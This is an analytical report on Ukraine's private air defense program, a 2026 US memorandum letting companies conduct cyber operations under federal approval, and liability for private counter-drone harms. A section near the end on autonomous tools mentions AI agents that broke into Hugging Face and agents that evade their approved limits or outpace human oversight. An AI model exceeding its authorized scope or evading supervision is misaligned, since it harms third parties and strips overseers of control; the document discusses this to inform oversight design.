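Since November 2025, Ukrainian companies have been able to form armed units that shoot down Russian drones. France and Poland let some companies stop drones in peacetime, but Ukraine's crews fire heavy machine guns in a war, under air force command. The arrangement tests how firmly a state can control weapons that a company owns, and it leaves unclear whether an employee who fires them is still a civilian.

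### Ukraine's program

Ukraine's government created its private air defense program with Resolution No. 1506 of November 19, 2025. The program is an experiment that can run only under martial law and for no more than two years, according to Melnychenko, in *A private air defence system has been launched in Ukraine*. An authorized company sets up an air defense group as one of its own departments. The group protects the company's property and, more broadly, the territory of Ukraine. It may use drones, small arms, anti-aircraft guns and missiles, radar and electronic warfare equipment.

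The program is mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport companies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Strengthening air defense*, other companies can join if they have the resources and meet security requirements, particularly if they already do security work or are allowed to handle explosives or make ammunition. Participants therefore include factories that guard themselves and security firms that sell air defense to clients.

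A company applies to the ministry with details of its resources and proposed crew. The ministry has ten days to decide, and an approved company then arranges its work with the regional air command, according to dev.ua's *How to organize the work of a private air defense company*. A rejected company can reapply a month later.

Crew members need medical clearance, a clean criminal record, and approval from the Security Service of Ukraine. Officials also check companies for Russian ties, according to AFP's *Ukraine lets firms deploy air defences against Russian attacks* (2026). Carmine Sky, a company that sells air defense as a service, gives recruits a polygraph test and repeats it every quarter, according to Reuters' *Private air defence takes off in Ukraine*. Another provider, Gvardiia, needs about three weeks to train a complete beginner to fly an interceptor drone. Recruits who do not qualify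 as pilots become spotters or technicians.

Companies buy some of their weapons and can borrow others, along with ammunition, from the air force. Resolution No. 290 of March 2, 2026 set out the lending procedure, under which the air force command decides on each transfer. Kohanets, in *Ukraine Allows Critical Firms to Build Their Own Air Defense*, describes the borrowed equipment as "not in frontline service". The weapons remain legally under military control, according to razomua.media's *Business Protects Itself*, and company officials who break the rules on storage or accounting may face criminal charges. To replace ammunition, a company must document what its crew fired, which gives the military some check on how the crew uses its guns.

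Yuriy Myronenko, the defense ministry official who designed the program, told AFP that the state does not limit which protective weapons companies can buy. He said they might eventually get shoulder-launched missiles that can bring down cruise missiles.

### Who decides to fire

Carmine Sky combines several layers of defense to suit each client's needs. Interceptor drones can intercept an attacker at some distance, while turrets with M2 Browning heavy machine guns cover the area around the site. Reuters visited a control room where operators holding gamepads searched for targets.

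The air command chooses the targets, taking into account the crew's weapons. Group leaders use the air force's digital command system, which lets commanders see "who is shooting down what, with which systems, which teams", as Myronenko put it. The air force also decides whether to open fire. "We cannot do so on our own," Carmine Sky's representative said.

Officials call the turrets "automated", while AFP described the guns used in the first shootdowns as remote-controlled. Both descriptions fit ZN.UA's account, in which a turret can search for a drone on its own but needs an operator's confirmation to fire.

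This limit probably comes more from procedure than from engineering. Promoters of another Ukrainian machine-gun turret, Sky Sentinel, advertised it in 2025 as working with almost no human involvement. If a gun can already find a target and aim at it, letting it fire by itself may take only a software change. The main safeguards are therefore the air force's permission and the operator's separate confirmation. The air force officer can see what else is in the air, including Ukrainian aircraft, while the operator can see what the gun is pointing at.

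Large attacks strain this procedure. In late March 2026, Russia fired nearly 1,000 drones in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds across the country. If many drones arrive together, an officer may have to approve a group of targets at once. The operator's confirmation would then be the only human check on each shot.

### What the crews have shot down

Private air defense had its first successes in March 2026, when a company in the Kharkiv region shot down several drones, including Shahed attack and Zala reconnaissance drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Private air defense is now operational*. The ministry had received 43 applications by June 8, according to bigmir)net's *До приватної ППО долучилися 30 компаній* (2026), and 62 by mid-July, according to Delo.ua's *Приватна ППО в Україні* (2026).

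*Приватна ППО в Україні* (Бережна, 2026) reports about 50 groups in October, some still in training. The latest total is in Укрінформ's *Приватна ППО знищила вже майже 90 повітряних цілей* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Companies authorized | Companies on duty | Targets destroyed so far | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 14 | 1 | Several | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| April 29 | 20 registered | 2 | No total | Reuters |
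| June 8 | 30 | Several | More than 20 | bigmir)net |
| Mid-July | 51 | 4 | More than 50 | Delo.ua |
| October 14 | Nearly 100 | 6 | More than 60 | Бережна |
| November 16 | No new figure | No new figure | Nearly 90 | Укрінформ |

The number of companies authorized to run their own air defense has grown much faster than the number actually doing so. A factory can be authorized long before it buys a gun or trains anyone to use it, so the count of authorized companies mostly measures interest in the program.

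Private companies contribute little to Ukraine's air defense. Ukrainian forces destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in large attacks in October, according to Укрінформ's *Сили оборони у жовтні знищили понад 8 тисяч російських дронів і ракет* (2026). The companies destroyed roughly 1% of that number in about eight months. By August their groups had gone on duty almost 400 times and destroyed more than 50 targets, or about one for every eight times on duty, according to Ракурс's *Частная ПВО уже сбила более 50 воздушных целей*. Still, a single interception may be worth the whole cost to a plant's owner.

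The totals in the table come from the Defense Ministry, which also promotes the program, and they are not entirely consistent. On October 14 the ministry named interceptor drones and turrets as the main weapons used to destroy the 60 or more targets. Two weeks later it credited turrets alone with more than 60, according to Укрінформ's *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей* (2026). Both statements could be true if interceptors, the companies' cheapest and most promising weapon, had destroyed very few targets.

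Mukhina (2026) reported on October 5, in *From making interceptors to guarding sky*, that the drone maker Wild Hornets said its unit had downed more than 50 Shaheds. If the ministry's total included all of these, very few would be left for every other company. Most likely, the unit destroyed many of them before it joined the program, so the ministry did not count them.

### Costs

The companies pay for their own air defense groups. Manufacturers put the price of a minimum set of equipment at 4 to 5 million hryvnias, or about $90,000 to $110,000, according to razomua.media. Delo.ua reports that protection for a large industrial site starts at around 20 million hryvnias, or about $450,000, and that comprehensive systems cost $250,000 to $500,000 or more. Delo.ua's two ranges overlap, so they are only a rough guide. Some interceptor drones cost less than $1,000 each, which is cheap enough to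 use against Shahed drones, but the company also has to pay a crew to be on duty every night.

Having companies pay for their own air defense spares the state budget, but it ties protection to what each company can afford. A profitable steelworks can buy several layers of defense, while a water company with an equally important pumping station may have to rely on the air force's overstretched teams. The option to borrow weapons reduces this difference somewhat.

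### Civilians or members of the armed forces

The law of armed conflict separates combatants from civilians. Combatants, mainly members of a state's armed forces, may fight, and the enemy may attack them at any time. If the enemy captures them, it must treat them as prisoners of war and may not punish them merely for fighting. Civilians have no right to fight, but the enemy may not attack them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

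There is a good argument that the company crews are combatants while on duty. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, a state's armed forces include all organized units under a command responsible to that state, regardless of who pays their wages. Ukraine's air force assigns the crews their targets and decides when they fire, and the ministry describes private air defense as "not an independent unit", according to Ukrinform's *Twenty-four companies join private air defense initiative*.

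The argument has two weak points. First, the protocol also requires an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of war, and a company can dismiss a disobedient gunner but cannot court-martial him. Second, Ukraine treats crew members as employees in other respects. They can fit shifts around civilian jobs and are exempt from mobilization, according to Andriy Ginkul of ARMADA, an association of drone makers. That exemption will make it harder for the government to argue that they already belong to the army.

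Ukraine has a separate program for air defense groups drawn from volunteer territorial formations. ArmyInform's *The government has improved the mechanisms for involving volunteer formations* (2026) describes these groups as an integrated part of the armed forces' air defense. Gvardiia recruits mainly from the same formations, so someone could fire at the same kind of drone as a volunteer one night and as a Gvardiia employee the next. Russia could more easily dispute that person's legal status while they were working for Gvardiia.

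The Third Geneva Convention also has an intermediate category for civilians who accompany the armed forces, such as supply contractors. If captured, they receive prisoner-of-war status, provided the armed forces have authorized them. This category could cover a technician who maintains a turret, but it does not give anyone the right to fire one.

### Direct participation in hostilities

If the crews are civilians, their protection from attack depends on whether shooting down a drone counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a three-part test for this in 2009. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that are protected from attack. It must also cause that harm directly and be designed to support one side in the conflict at the expense of the other.

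Destroying a Shahed on the air force's orders meets all three conditions. This is true even though the crew is defending a site, because the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence".

The Red Cross guidance excludes people who use force only to defend themselves or others against unlawful violence. A night watchman who fires a rifle at a drone diving at his apartment block could rely on this exception. A company crew would struggle to do so, especially if its plant makes artillery shells, since Russia may lawfully attack such a plant. The exception is also hard to apply to Zala drones because they carry out reconnaissance, so a crew that shoots one down usually isn't stopping an attack in progress.

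Members of the same crew may differ in whether they take a direct part in hostilities. An interceptor pilot clearly does, as does a spotter who passes on a drone's position for someone to shoot at, but an accountant who orders ammunition does not. Civilians lose their protection from attack while taking part and while traveling to and from the position, but regain it once they are home. The Red Cross guidance treats people whose continuous job is to fight for an armed group as members of that group, who may be attacked at any time. A full-time gunner therefore has less legal protection than an engineer who serves one night a month.

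| Status | When the enemy may attack | After capture |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces | At any time | Prisoner of war, with no punishment merely for fighting |
| Civilian who takes a direct part | While taking part | The captor may prosecute under its own criminal law |
| Civilian who only accompanies the forces | Not as a target, but an attack on troops nearby may lawfully harm them | Prisoner of war |

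### A captured employee

A company's gunners realistically risk capture mainly near the front, for instance if Russian troops overran a plant in the Kharkiv region. If Russia regarded a captured gunner as a civilian, it could try him for destroying its drones. Taking part in hostilities is not a war crime in itself, but a civilian who does so lacks a soldier's immunity from ordinary criminal charges. He would still be entitled to basic guarantees such as humane treatment and a fair trial.

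Under the First Additional Protocol, a captured gunner is presumed to be a prisoner of war if he claims that status or his own side claims it for him, until a competent tribunal decides otherwise. Ukraine could easily strengthen the claim by stating in law that company crews belong to the armed forces while on duty, giving them identity cards and requiring them to wear a distinctive sign. But Russia has put on trial Ukrainian soldiers whose status was much clearer, including members of the Azov regiment, so these measures would not guarantee that captured crews were treated well.

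### The factory as a target

A turret that fires at Russian drones is a military objective that Russia may attack, but the factory beneath it does not automatically become one. An attacker must show that the factory itself makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If the factory bakes bread, Russia may aim at the turret but must take precautions to spare the factory, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

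An air defense gun at a bakery brings danger closer to the bakers. The First Additional Protocol requires the defending side to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. Ukraine can argue that this isn't feasible when Russia attacks the civilian site itself, because a machine gun must be near whatever it protects. A company can still reduce the risk by placing its guns and control room away from the night shift.

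Under a special rule, a state may put weapons at dams, dikes and nuclear power stations solely to defend them, and the enemy may not attack these weapons as long as they are used only to repel attacks on the protected works. The rule does not cover ordinary power stations. It also creates a difficulty for the Ukrainian model, because if the air command told a dam's crew to shoot at a drone bound for a distant city, the weapon would no longer be defending only the dam and could lose its protection.

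Russia attacked Ukraine's power stations long before companies installed weapons at them, so a station's legal status may matter more in court than in Russia's choice of targets. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on the electricity grid. A defendant might argue that a company's turret had made a power station a lawful target. That argument would be weak for strikes that destroyed the turbines, and it could not justify strikes made before the turret was installed.

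### The Gulf and Russia

Companies in the Gulf faced similar attacks in 2026, when drones struck a commercial data center during the war with Iran. A US company ordered a $20 million counter-drone system for an oil and gas site in the region, while a comprehensive Ukrainian system might cost $500,000.

The host country's law determines whether a company may jam or shoot down drones at such a site. American export law may also limit what equipment the company can send there and who can use it. In the terms of the Montreux Document, the host is the territorial state and the United States is the home state, but neither role includes command over a crew. Unless the host's armed forces take command, a site manager or a contractor may give the order to fire. The Gulf's airspace is busy with airliners and military aircraft, so a private crew without a military radar picture could easily hit one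 of them by mistake.

Foreign staff would have a weaker claim to combatant status than Ukrainian employees unless the host country enrolled them in its forces. Some could not lawfully take the job. Swiss law, for example, bans direct participation in hostilities abroad, so a Zurich security company could probably sell radar to a Gulf refinery in wartime, but not provide a crew to shoot down military drones.

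Ukrainian drones regularly hit Russian refineries. In February 2023 the Russian government allowed the oil company Gazprom Neft to set up its own security organization. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin signed a law letting the authorities call up reservists to protect critical facilities. Regional governments have recruited reservists to guard refineries and other sites.

Russia sends reservists serving under its defense ministry to private sites, while Ukraine places private employees under military command. The Russian reservist is therefore much more clearly a member of the armed forces than a Ukrainian company's gunner. Neither Russian measure settles who may order a refinery's own guards to fire at a drone.

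### State control, and what the war conceals

Ukraine's program is good evidence that a state can keep control of weapons it does not own. The companies depend on the air force for permission, targets and, in some cases, guns and ammunition, which gives it power over them. The command system also records which team shot at what, so the air force could investigate a mistake without relying only on the company's account.

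A company's interests can still differ from the air force's. Suppose two drones approach, one heading for the factory that paid for the turret and the other for a nearby hospital. Under the program's rules, the air command chooses the target. The factory's owner may accept this in a war for national survival, but might be less willing to keep paying if the command often put other sites first. razomua.media describes crews as working only on their own company's territory, which would make such conflicts rarer, but the resolution gives them the broader purpose of protecting Ukraine.

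The war also makes it easier to tell hostile drones from harmless ones, which is the hardest part of the job. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in February 2022, so an unknown drone flying toward a power station at night is very probably hostile. By contrast, most of the hundreds of drones that entered restricted airspace over American stadiums during the World Cup were presumably harmless. A crew that performs well in Kharkiv has therefore not shown that it could tell a saboteur's drone from a photographer's in a peacetime city such as Warsaw.

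The official totals include only successes, not missed shots, damage from falling debris or Ukrainian drones hit by mistake. A heavy machine-gun bullet that misses can travel more than six kilometers before it lands. People under nightly attack may accept that risk because a Shahed that gets through is far worse. But the same gun beside a German substation would probably endanger more people than it protected.

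The program must end when martial law does, or around November 2027 at the latest. The companies will then have to return the weapons they borrowed, but they will still have the guns they bought and crews trained to fire them. Ukraine has no experience yet of taking such weapons from their owners.

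## Private cyber operations under government authority

Ukraine lets company crews shoot at drones only under air force command, and in August 2026 the United States adopted a similar arrangement for hacking. A presidential memorandum ordered a program in which private companies may break into foreign criminals' computers on the government's behalf if federal officials approve each operation. Governments have given private parties such powers before, most famously at sea.

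### Letters of marque

Medieval rulers gave letters of reprisal to merchants whom foreigners had robbed. The merchant could then seize goods from the robbers' countrymen, up to the value of the loss. By the eighteenth century governments mostly used a related document, the letter of marque, to commission private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime. A crew that did the same without a commission risked hanging for piracy.

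Under a US act of 1812, the shipowner first had to post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men, to guarantee that the crew would obey the law and pay for any wrongful damage. The crew could not sell a captured ship until a prize court had examined the capture. If the ship turned out to be neutral, the court returned it and could order the captors to pay damages.

A prize court would be hard to reproduce for hacking, because a court can hold a captured ship and return it if it rules the capture unlawful, but it cannot return a database that a company has already wiped.

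Seven powers, including Britain, France and Russia, abolished privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856, and most other seafaring states later joined them. The United States refused, partly because it relied on private ships to make up for a small navy. Its Constitution still lets Congress grant letters of marque, although the government has issued none since the War of 1812.

Several Republicans tried to revive letters of marque in 2025. Representative Tim Burchett and Senator Mike Lee proposed them against drug cartels, and Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act applied the idea to cybercrime. Schweikert's bill would have let the president commission private parties to seize, outside the United States, people he judged to belong to a cybercrime enterprise, along with their property. The president would also have set the bond. The bill had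 no equivalent of the prize court, so a company could have taken a suspect's cryptocurrency without any judge deciding afterward whether it had the right person. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

### Court-ordered takedowns

Since 2010 Microsoft has used lawsuits to disrupt botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by criminals. Its first target was Waledac, which Microsoft thought could send more than 1.5 billion spam messages a day. The hijacked machines found their controllers through 277 domain names ending in .com. Microsoft sued the unknown people behind those names and asked a federal judge in Virginia to act before the defendants learned of the case and moved elsewhere. The judge ordered VeriSign, the American company that manages .com, to disable the names.

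In later cases judges have often let Microsoft redirect the domain names to its own servers. The hijacked machines then contact Microsoft instead of the criminals, and internet providers can warn the machines' owners. The companies that control the names carry out the court's order, so Microsoft doesn't break into anything. But a judge in Virginia cannot give orders to a hosting company in Moscow, and criminals can register new names abroad.

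A judge's approval does not prevent mistakes. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order covering 22 domains belonging to No-IP, whose service criminals were abusing. Microsoft meant to let lawful traffic through, but a technical error took many of No-IP's ordinary customers offline. But No-IP knew who had caused the outage and which court to complain to, and Microsoft soon returned the domains.

### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

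On March 6, 2026, the Trump administration published its cyber strategy, whose promise to "unleash the private sector" revived the hack-back debate. Besides hacking, the strategy emphasized dismantling the infrastructure criminals depend on, including their finances, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases New National Cyber Strategy and Executive Order*. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, which directed agencies to plan how to prevent, investigate and dismantle international cybercrime, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*.

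Neither document made clear what companies would be allowed to do. Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke only of exchanging information to help the government act, according to the news site CyberScoop. But executives interviewed in April expected the government to hire companies for offensive work, according to Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026). The memorandum of August 12 confirmed their expectation.

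*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, notes that contractors have long supplied the government with tools and access for offensive cyber operations, or produced effects within their own infrastructure. Under the memorandum, a company can now operate inside someone else's computer itself.

### What the memorandum allows

The memorandum covers two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer without its owner's permission to collect information, including information for a later attack. It may briefly disrupt the system if that is essential to the surveillance. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data.

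The White House left the detailed procedures to the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, but the text sets out the main steps:

1. The company undergoes vetting of its skills, record, staff and premises, and signs a contract with one of the two departments. The department may require a bond of at least $1 million.
2. It collects information about a criminal group, partly from victims and public agencies with which it has commercial agreements. It must disclose all these agreements.
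3. It proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, a body that dates from a 2025 executive order on immigration.
4. Officials check that the target qualifies and that the operation will not disrupt the work of the military, the intelligence agencies or other departments.
5. The program's two directors, one from each department, review the plan and give the company written approval and instructions.
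6. The company acts under federal supervision and reports what it did.

It is unclear whether both directors must approve each operation. One clause lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other, but another requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review and approve every plan.

The bond resembles the privateer's but serves a narrower purpose. A company forfeits it for breaking its contract with the government, and the memorandum does not provide for using the money to compensate third parties for damage.

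The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out that the text does not settle whether someone more senior could approve such an operation. Because of the word "likely", the directors could also still approve operations with a small chance of killing someone.

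Many serious harms fall below this limit. Suppose a gang keeps its tools on a rented server that also runs a small company's payroll. Destroying the server would leave the company's employees unpaid, but the memorandum would not forbid it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how officials will assess such risks to shared services and hijacked systems.

If a company discovers that an operation has exceeded its approved limits, it must stop, limit its retention and use of any data it should not have collected, and immediately notify the center. The memorandum gives three examples: accidentally targeting an American, a system located in the United States, or a system under an American's control. A hijacked hospital server in Germany fits none of these examples. The company would have to stop if the server was outside the approved plan, but not if the plan included it because nobody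 had realized it belonged to a hospital.

### Criminals, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise

The program may target any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests, unless the group is one of a foreign state's own institutions or is "wholly operated" on such a state's orders. Officials must assume a group has no such connection "unless clear intelligence exists" to establish it.

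The presumption favors attacking when it is unclear whether a state runs a group. Suppose American agencies are following 100 groups, of which 80 are ordinary gangs and 20 are state units posing as gangs. If the agencies have clear intelligence on 12 of the state units, companies may target all 80 gangs, but also the other eight state units. If the presumption were reversed, a group would be off limits unless clear intelligence showed that no state ran it. If the agencies had such intelligence on 50 of the gangs, companies would hit no state units, but the other 30 gangs would escape.

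The word "wholly" widens the program further. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing criminal hackers who had broken into Yahoo. Prosecutors said one of the hackers also hacked for personal profit. A group that works this way is not wholly under state direction, so it could be a lawful target under the program even if American intelligence knew the full extent of its work for the state.

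The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thinks the memorandum can allow operations against gangs that receive state support, and the text supports this reading, although CSIS reads it as forbidding operations against "state-associated groups". Cooper and Chertoff suspect that disrupting state-supported gangs may even be a priority.

The presumption has a practical reason. CSIS warns that separating criminals from state hackers can take months of intelligence work, and by then the chance to act may have passed. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that the uncertainty might also give Washington leverage, because if a company hit a known gang, Moscow would have to accept the damage or admit a connection. But he added that accidentally hitting Russian intelligence personnel could have much greater consequences.

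Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm, supports more action against Russian hackers but expects companies with incomplete information to be wrong sometimes. Intelligence agencies can correct some of these errors when they review a plan, though they may be unable to tell the company why they object. CSIS proposes that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share its intelligence on them.

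The presumption would be easier to defend if it varied with the type of operation, but the memorandum applies the same standard to reading a server and destroying one. If a company secretly reading a server finds a military unit using it, officials can still call the operation off, but they would learn of the mistake too late if the company had already destroyed the server.

### What participants still risk

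The memorandum echoes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for law enforcement by describing the program as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations". It also requires every operation to take place on the government's behalf and under its supervision. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, the argument for covering companies is that the exemption, though it does not mention private parties, does not require an agency to use its own employees.

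This reading is plausible, but judges have rarely had to consider it. Cooper and Chertoff note that federal agents who dismantled botnets or removed malware have usually had a court's permission or worked with foreign partners, so they did not need to rely on the exemption. It is also uncertain whether an operation under the new program would need a warrant.

The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for an operation that the department itself approved. A later administration might prosecute, since prosecutors generally have five years to bring such charges. The company could then argue that it had reasonably relied on written approval from officials, a defense American courts sometimes accept. It could not rely on the memorandum alone, which, under its final section, creates no right enforceable against the government.

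State law is a separate risk. Federal officers are generally immune from state prosecution for acts that their duties require, but Cooper and Chertoff say it is unclear whether this immunity extends to private companies.

Foreign law may be the most serious risk for individual employees, because a U.S. official's approval does not make an intrusion lawful in the country where the server is located. The United States has taken the same position toward other countries' contractors. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for its government, and did not treat that government's approval as an excuse. Employees of a participating American company could face similar charges in Russia or China, or even in a friendly country whose servers the operation passed through, and might have to avoid traveling there for years.

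The memorandum also contains no promise of indemnity, under which the government would cover a company's losses or legal bills. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) discusses the possibility of indemnity under federal law, which allows some agencies to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks. The departments could negotiate similar terms in their contracts under the program. Without them, a company would have to find out whether its own insurance covers deliberate hacking for the government.

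Criminal groups may also retaliate. The administration counts Mexican drug cartels as transnational criminal organizations, and CSIS reports that companies have raised serious concerns about revenge against their staff. The institute wants the FBI to prepare plans for protecting them. Keeping a company's role secret would help only until someone exposed it.

### Supporters and critics

The White House justifies the program by the scale of the losses. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to its *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Much of this was fraud, in which criminals deceive victims into sending the money themselves, so destroying servers may only interrupt the fraud.

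CSIS makes a stronger case for starting small, with a pilot program to seize criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, which specialists had already suggested. A seizure deprives criminals of something they cannot easily replace, and if the company takes the wrong wallet, the government can return the money. A prize court would work better for cryptocurrency than for servers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the program is hack-back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes participants as counterattacking on behalf of victims, while WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) treats them as contractors supporting the government.

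Although federal officials make the final decision, a victim may influence whom the government attacks. The memorandum lets companies make commercial agreements with victims, receive information from them and propose operations. A bank could therefore pay skilled investigators to prepare a plan against the gang that robbed it, while a pensioner who had lost her savings to a scam could not. Privateers similarly preferred rich cargoes. The government could reduce the bias toward wealthy victims by ranking gangs according to the harm they do and asking companies for plans against the worst.

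Several critics accept the aim but object to the method. One critic quoted by The Record wanted the government to settle the legal authority with Congress instead of relying on a memorandum. CSIS also wants Congress involved, and proposes blanket legal protection for participants, with a review after a year. This protection would remove much of their uncertainty under American law, but it would also give them less reason to be careful unless it excluded operations that went beyond the approved plan.

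Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, thought the program might work with strong oversight but saw "so much of a chance of that going wrong". He would prefer the government to choose the targets itself, using intelligence from companies and its own agencies.

Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* raises the question of what trained staff will do after they leave the program. This concern has a precedent in a 2021 case, in which three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve charges over their hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates.

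### The program at the end of 2026

The directors had until October 11 to write the operating procedures, and the memorandum forbids them to approve any operation that does not follow those procedures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on October 15 that the administration was still working to staff the program's leadership. The government had not settled how to pay companies or what protection to give them.

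As of early December, the government had apparently neither published the procedures nor named a participating company. Some of this work may be secret, since a classified annex governs parts of the program. The directors must send the White House a report on the program by February 8, 2027, but the memorandum does not require them to send it to Congress.

Federal law generally prohibits agencies from accepting free services, as Cooper and Chertoff point out, so the departments will probably have to pay for operations. If they pay for each server destroyed, companies will have reason to propose easy targets. A fixed fee would avoid this but might attract companies that do very little.

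### Written approval and autonomous tools

The memorandum requires written approval of each operation, and a single approved plan could cover thousands of actions. No official could approve each action separately at the speed of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which acted about once every ten seconds.

Whether a person really controls the operation therefore depends on how precisely the plan is written, even when a director has signed it. If the directors approve deleting stolen files from three named servers between midnight and 6 a.m., software can carry out the work without making any important decision. But a plan to disrupt a gang's infrastructure "wherever located" leaves the software to choose the targets.

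Gangs often move to new servers during an operation, so companies will want the broader kind of approval. One compromise would let the software follow a gang to a new server and watch it, but require a new signature before it damages anything there. Watching would still need approval, because unauthorized access counts as an operation under the memorandum even if the company only looks. Daniel knew of no precedent for coordinating government decisions and private activity in anything close to real time.

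Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that autonomous tools will outpace human oversight and make operations more likely to exceed their approved limits. Such a failure could expose the company to liability. Cooper and Chertoff argue that an agent that evades its limits is by definition acting outside government supervision, and the company's legal protection depends on that supervision. The Supreme Court recently denied contractors immunity for conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorize.

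The duty to stop works only if the company notices that something has gone wrong. A person who opens a file full of patient records will probably notice, but a software agent working through a list of servers may not recognize them, and its supervisor may not read the log until morning. The procedures could require the software to check each computer's location and apparent owner before entering it, and to halt if either is unexpected. These checks would miss some hijacked machines, which is a reason to forbid automatic destruction even when automatic surveillance is acceptable.

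The memorandum directs the National Coordination Center to use automation "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". The automation must comply with the memorandum's other requirements, so software may compare a proposed target with lists of other agencies' operations or check that a plan is complete, but it cannot replace the directors' approval.

AI could make the directors' approval less meaningful. If companies use it to prepare 100 plans a week, a director who spends half an hour on each will have 50 hours of reading. The center might then give the directors automatic summaries and risk scores, and they may stop reading the plans themselves. A weekly limit on plans would leave the directors time to read them, but it would reduce the scale that the White House wants from private companies.

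Federal policy also reserves inherently governmental functions for public employees. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how much discretion a company may have within an approved operation, especially when conditions change quickly. An agent that picks the next server exercises some of that discretion, though no company or government employee has made the choice.

### Japan keeps the power with the state

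Japan passed a law on active cyber defense in May 2025. It allows police to enter and disable computers used for serious attacks, including computers abroad, and the prime minister can order the armed forces to help against especially sophisticated attacks on important systems. An independent commission must normally approve an operation beforehand, although officials may inform it afterward in an emergency. Officials must also consult the foreign minister about operations against servers abroad. The law takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027.

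In Japan, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents, and companies can agree to share communications data with the government. Neither gains the right to enter an attacker's computer, and the country's law against unauthorized access still applies to them.

| System | Who approves | Who acts | Who checks independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of marque | The government, by a general commission | A private ship | A prize court, after the capture |
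| Court-ordered takedown | A judge | Companies that control the domain names or servers | The same court |
| US program of 2026 | Two federal officials | A company under contract | A court only where the law requires it |
| Japan's law of 2025 | An independent commission | Police or armed forces | The same commission |

The Japanese model avoids several of the American program's problems. A police officer clearly exercises public power, so an exemption for law enforcement would cover him, and no victim can hire him to prepare an attack on its enemies. Other countries may still regard the intrusion as illegal, and an officer can destroy the wrong server as easily as a contractor can.

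Japan's government must also recruit enough skilled people to do the work, in competition with companies that pay more. Its police can buy software and advice from those companies, but they need enough expertise of their own to judge what they are buying. The United States would need the same expertise to supervise its contractors, since a director's approval of an operation is useful only if the director understands it.

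## Who pays when a private system harms the wrong party

Criminal law can punish a company whose system attacks the wrong person, drone or computer, but it seldom compensates the victim. Compensation comes mainly from tort law and insurance. Several companies usually share responsibility for one system, and each has reasons to blame the others.

### The possible defendants

Suppose a power company owns a counter-drone system, and a security contractor's staff supervise it. The system misidentifies a surveyor's drone as an attacker and sends an interceptor to ram it. The wreckage breaks a cyclist's leg on a public road.

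The cyclist may have three kinds of claim. For negligence, she must prove that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the law imposes it only for certain activities and objects. Product liability, which covers defective products, is strict in the European Union once the victim proves the defect. Many American courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable, safer alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test.

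| Defendant | Negligence | Strict or product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Poor settings, maintenance or supervision | Strict if the activity is abnormally dangerous, or if national law makes whoever controls an object pay |
| Security contractor | Mistakes by its staff; poor training | The same, if it controls the system |
| Client that buys protection as a service | Hiring an incompetent contractor; bad instructions | Sometimes liable for a contractor's especially dangerous work |
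| Maker | Careless design or testing | Product liability |
| Software supplier | Careless code or updates | Product liability, if the law treats software as a product |
| State | Careless supervision, if it allows people to sue it | Rarely |

American courts impose strict liability for blasting with explosives. They might extend it to firing a heavy machine gun beside a road, but the argument for extending it to a net fired over a company's own land would be weaker. French law is more favorable to victims, because it makes whoever has the use, direction and control of an object liable for the harm it does. A cyclist hurt by a power company's system would not have to show that the company was careless, though the company could argue that a contractor had control of the system at the time.

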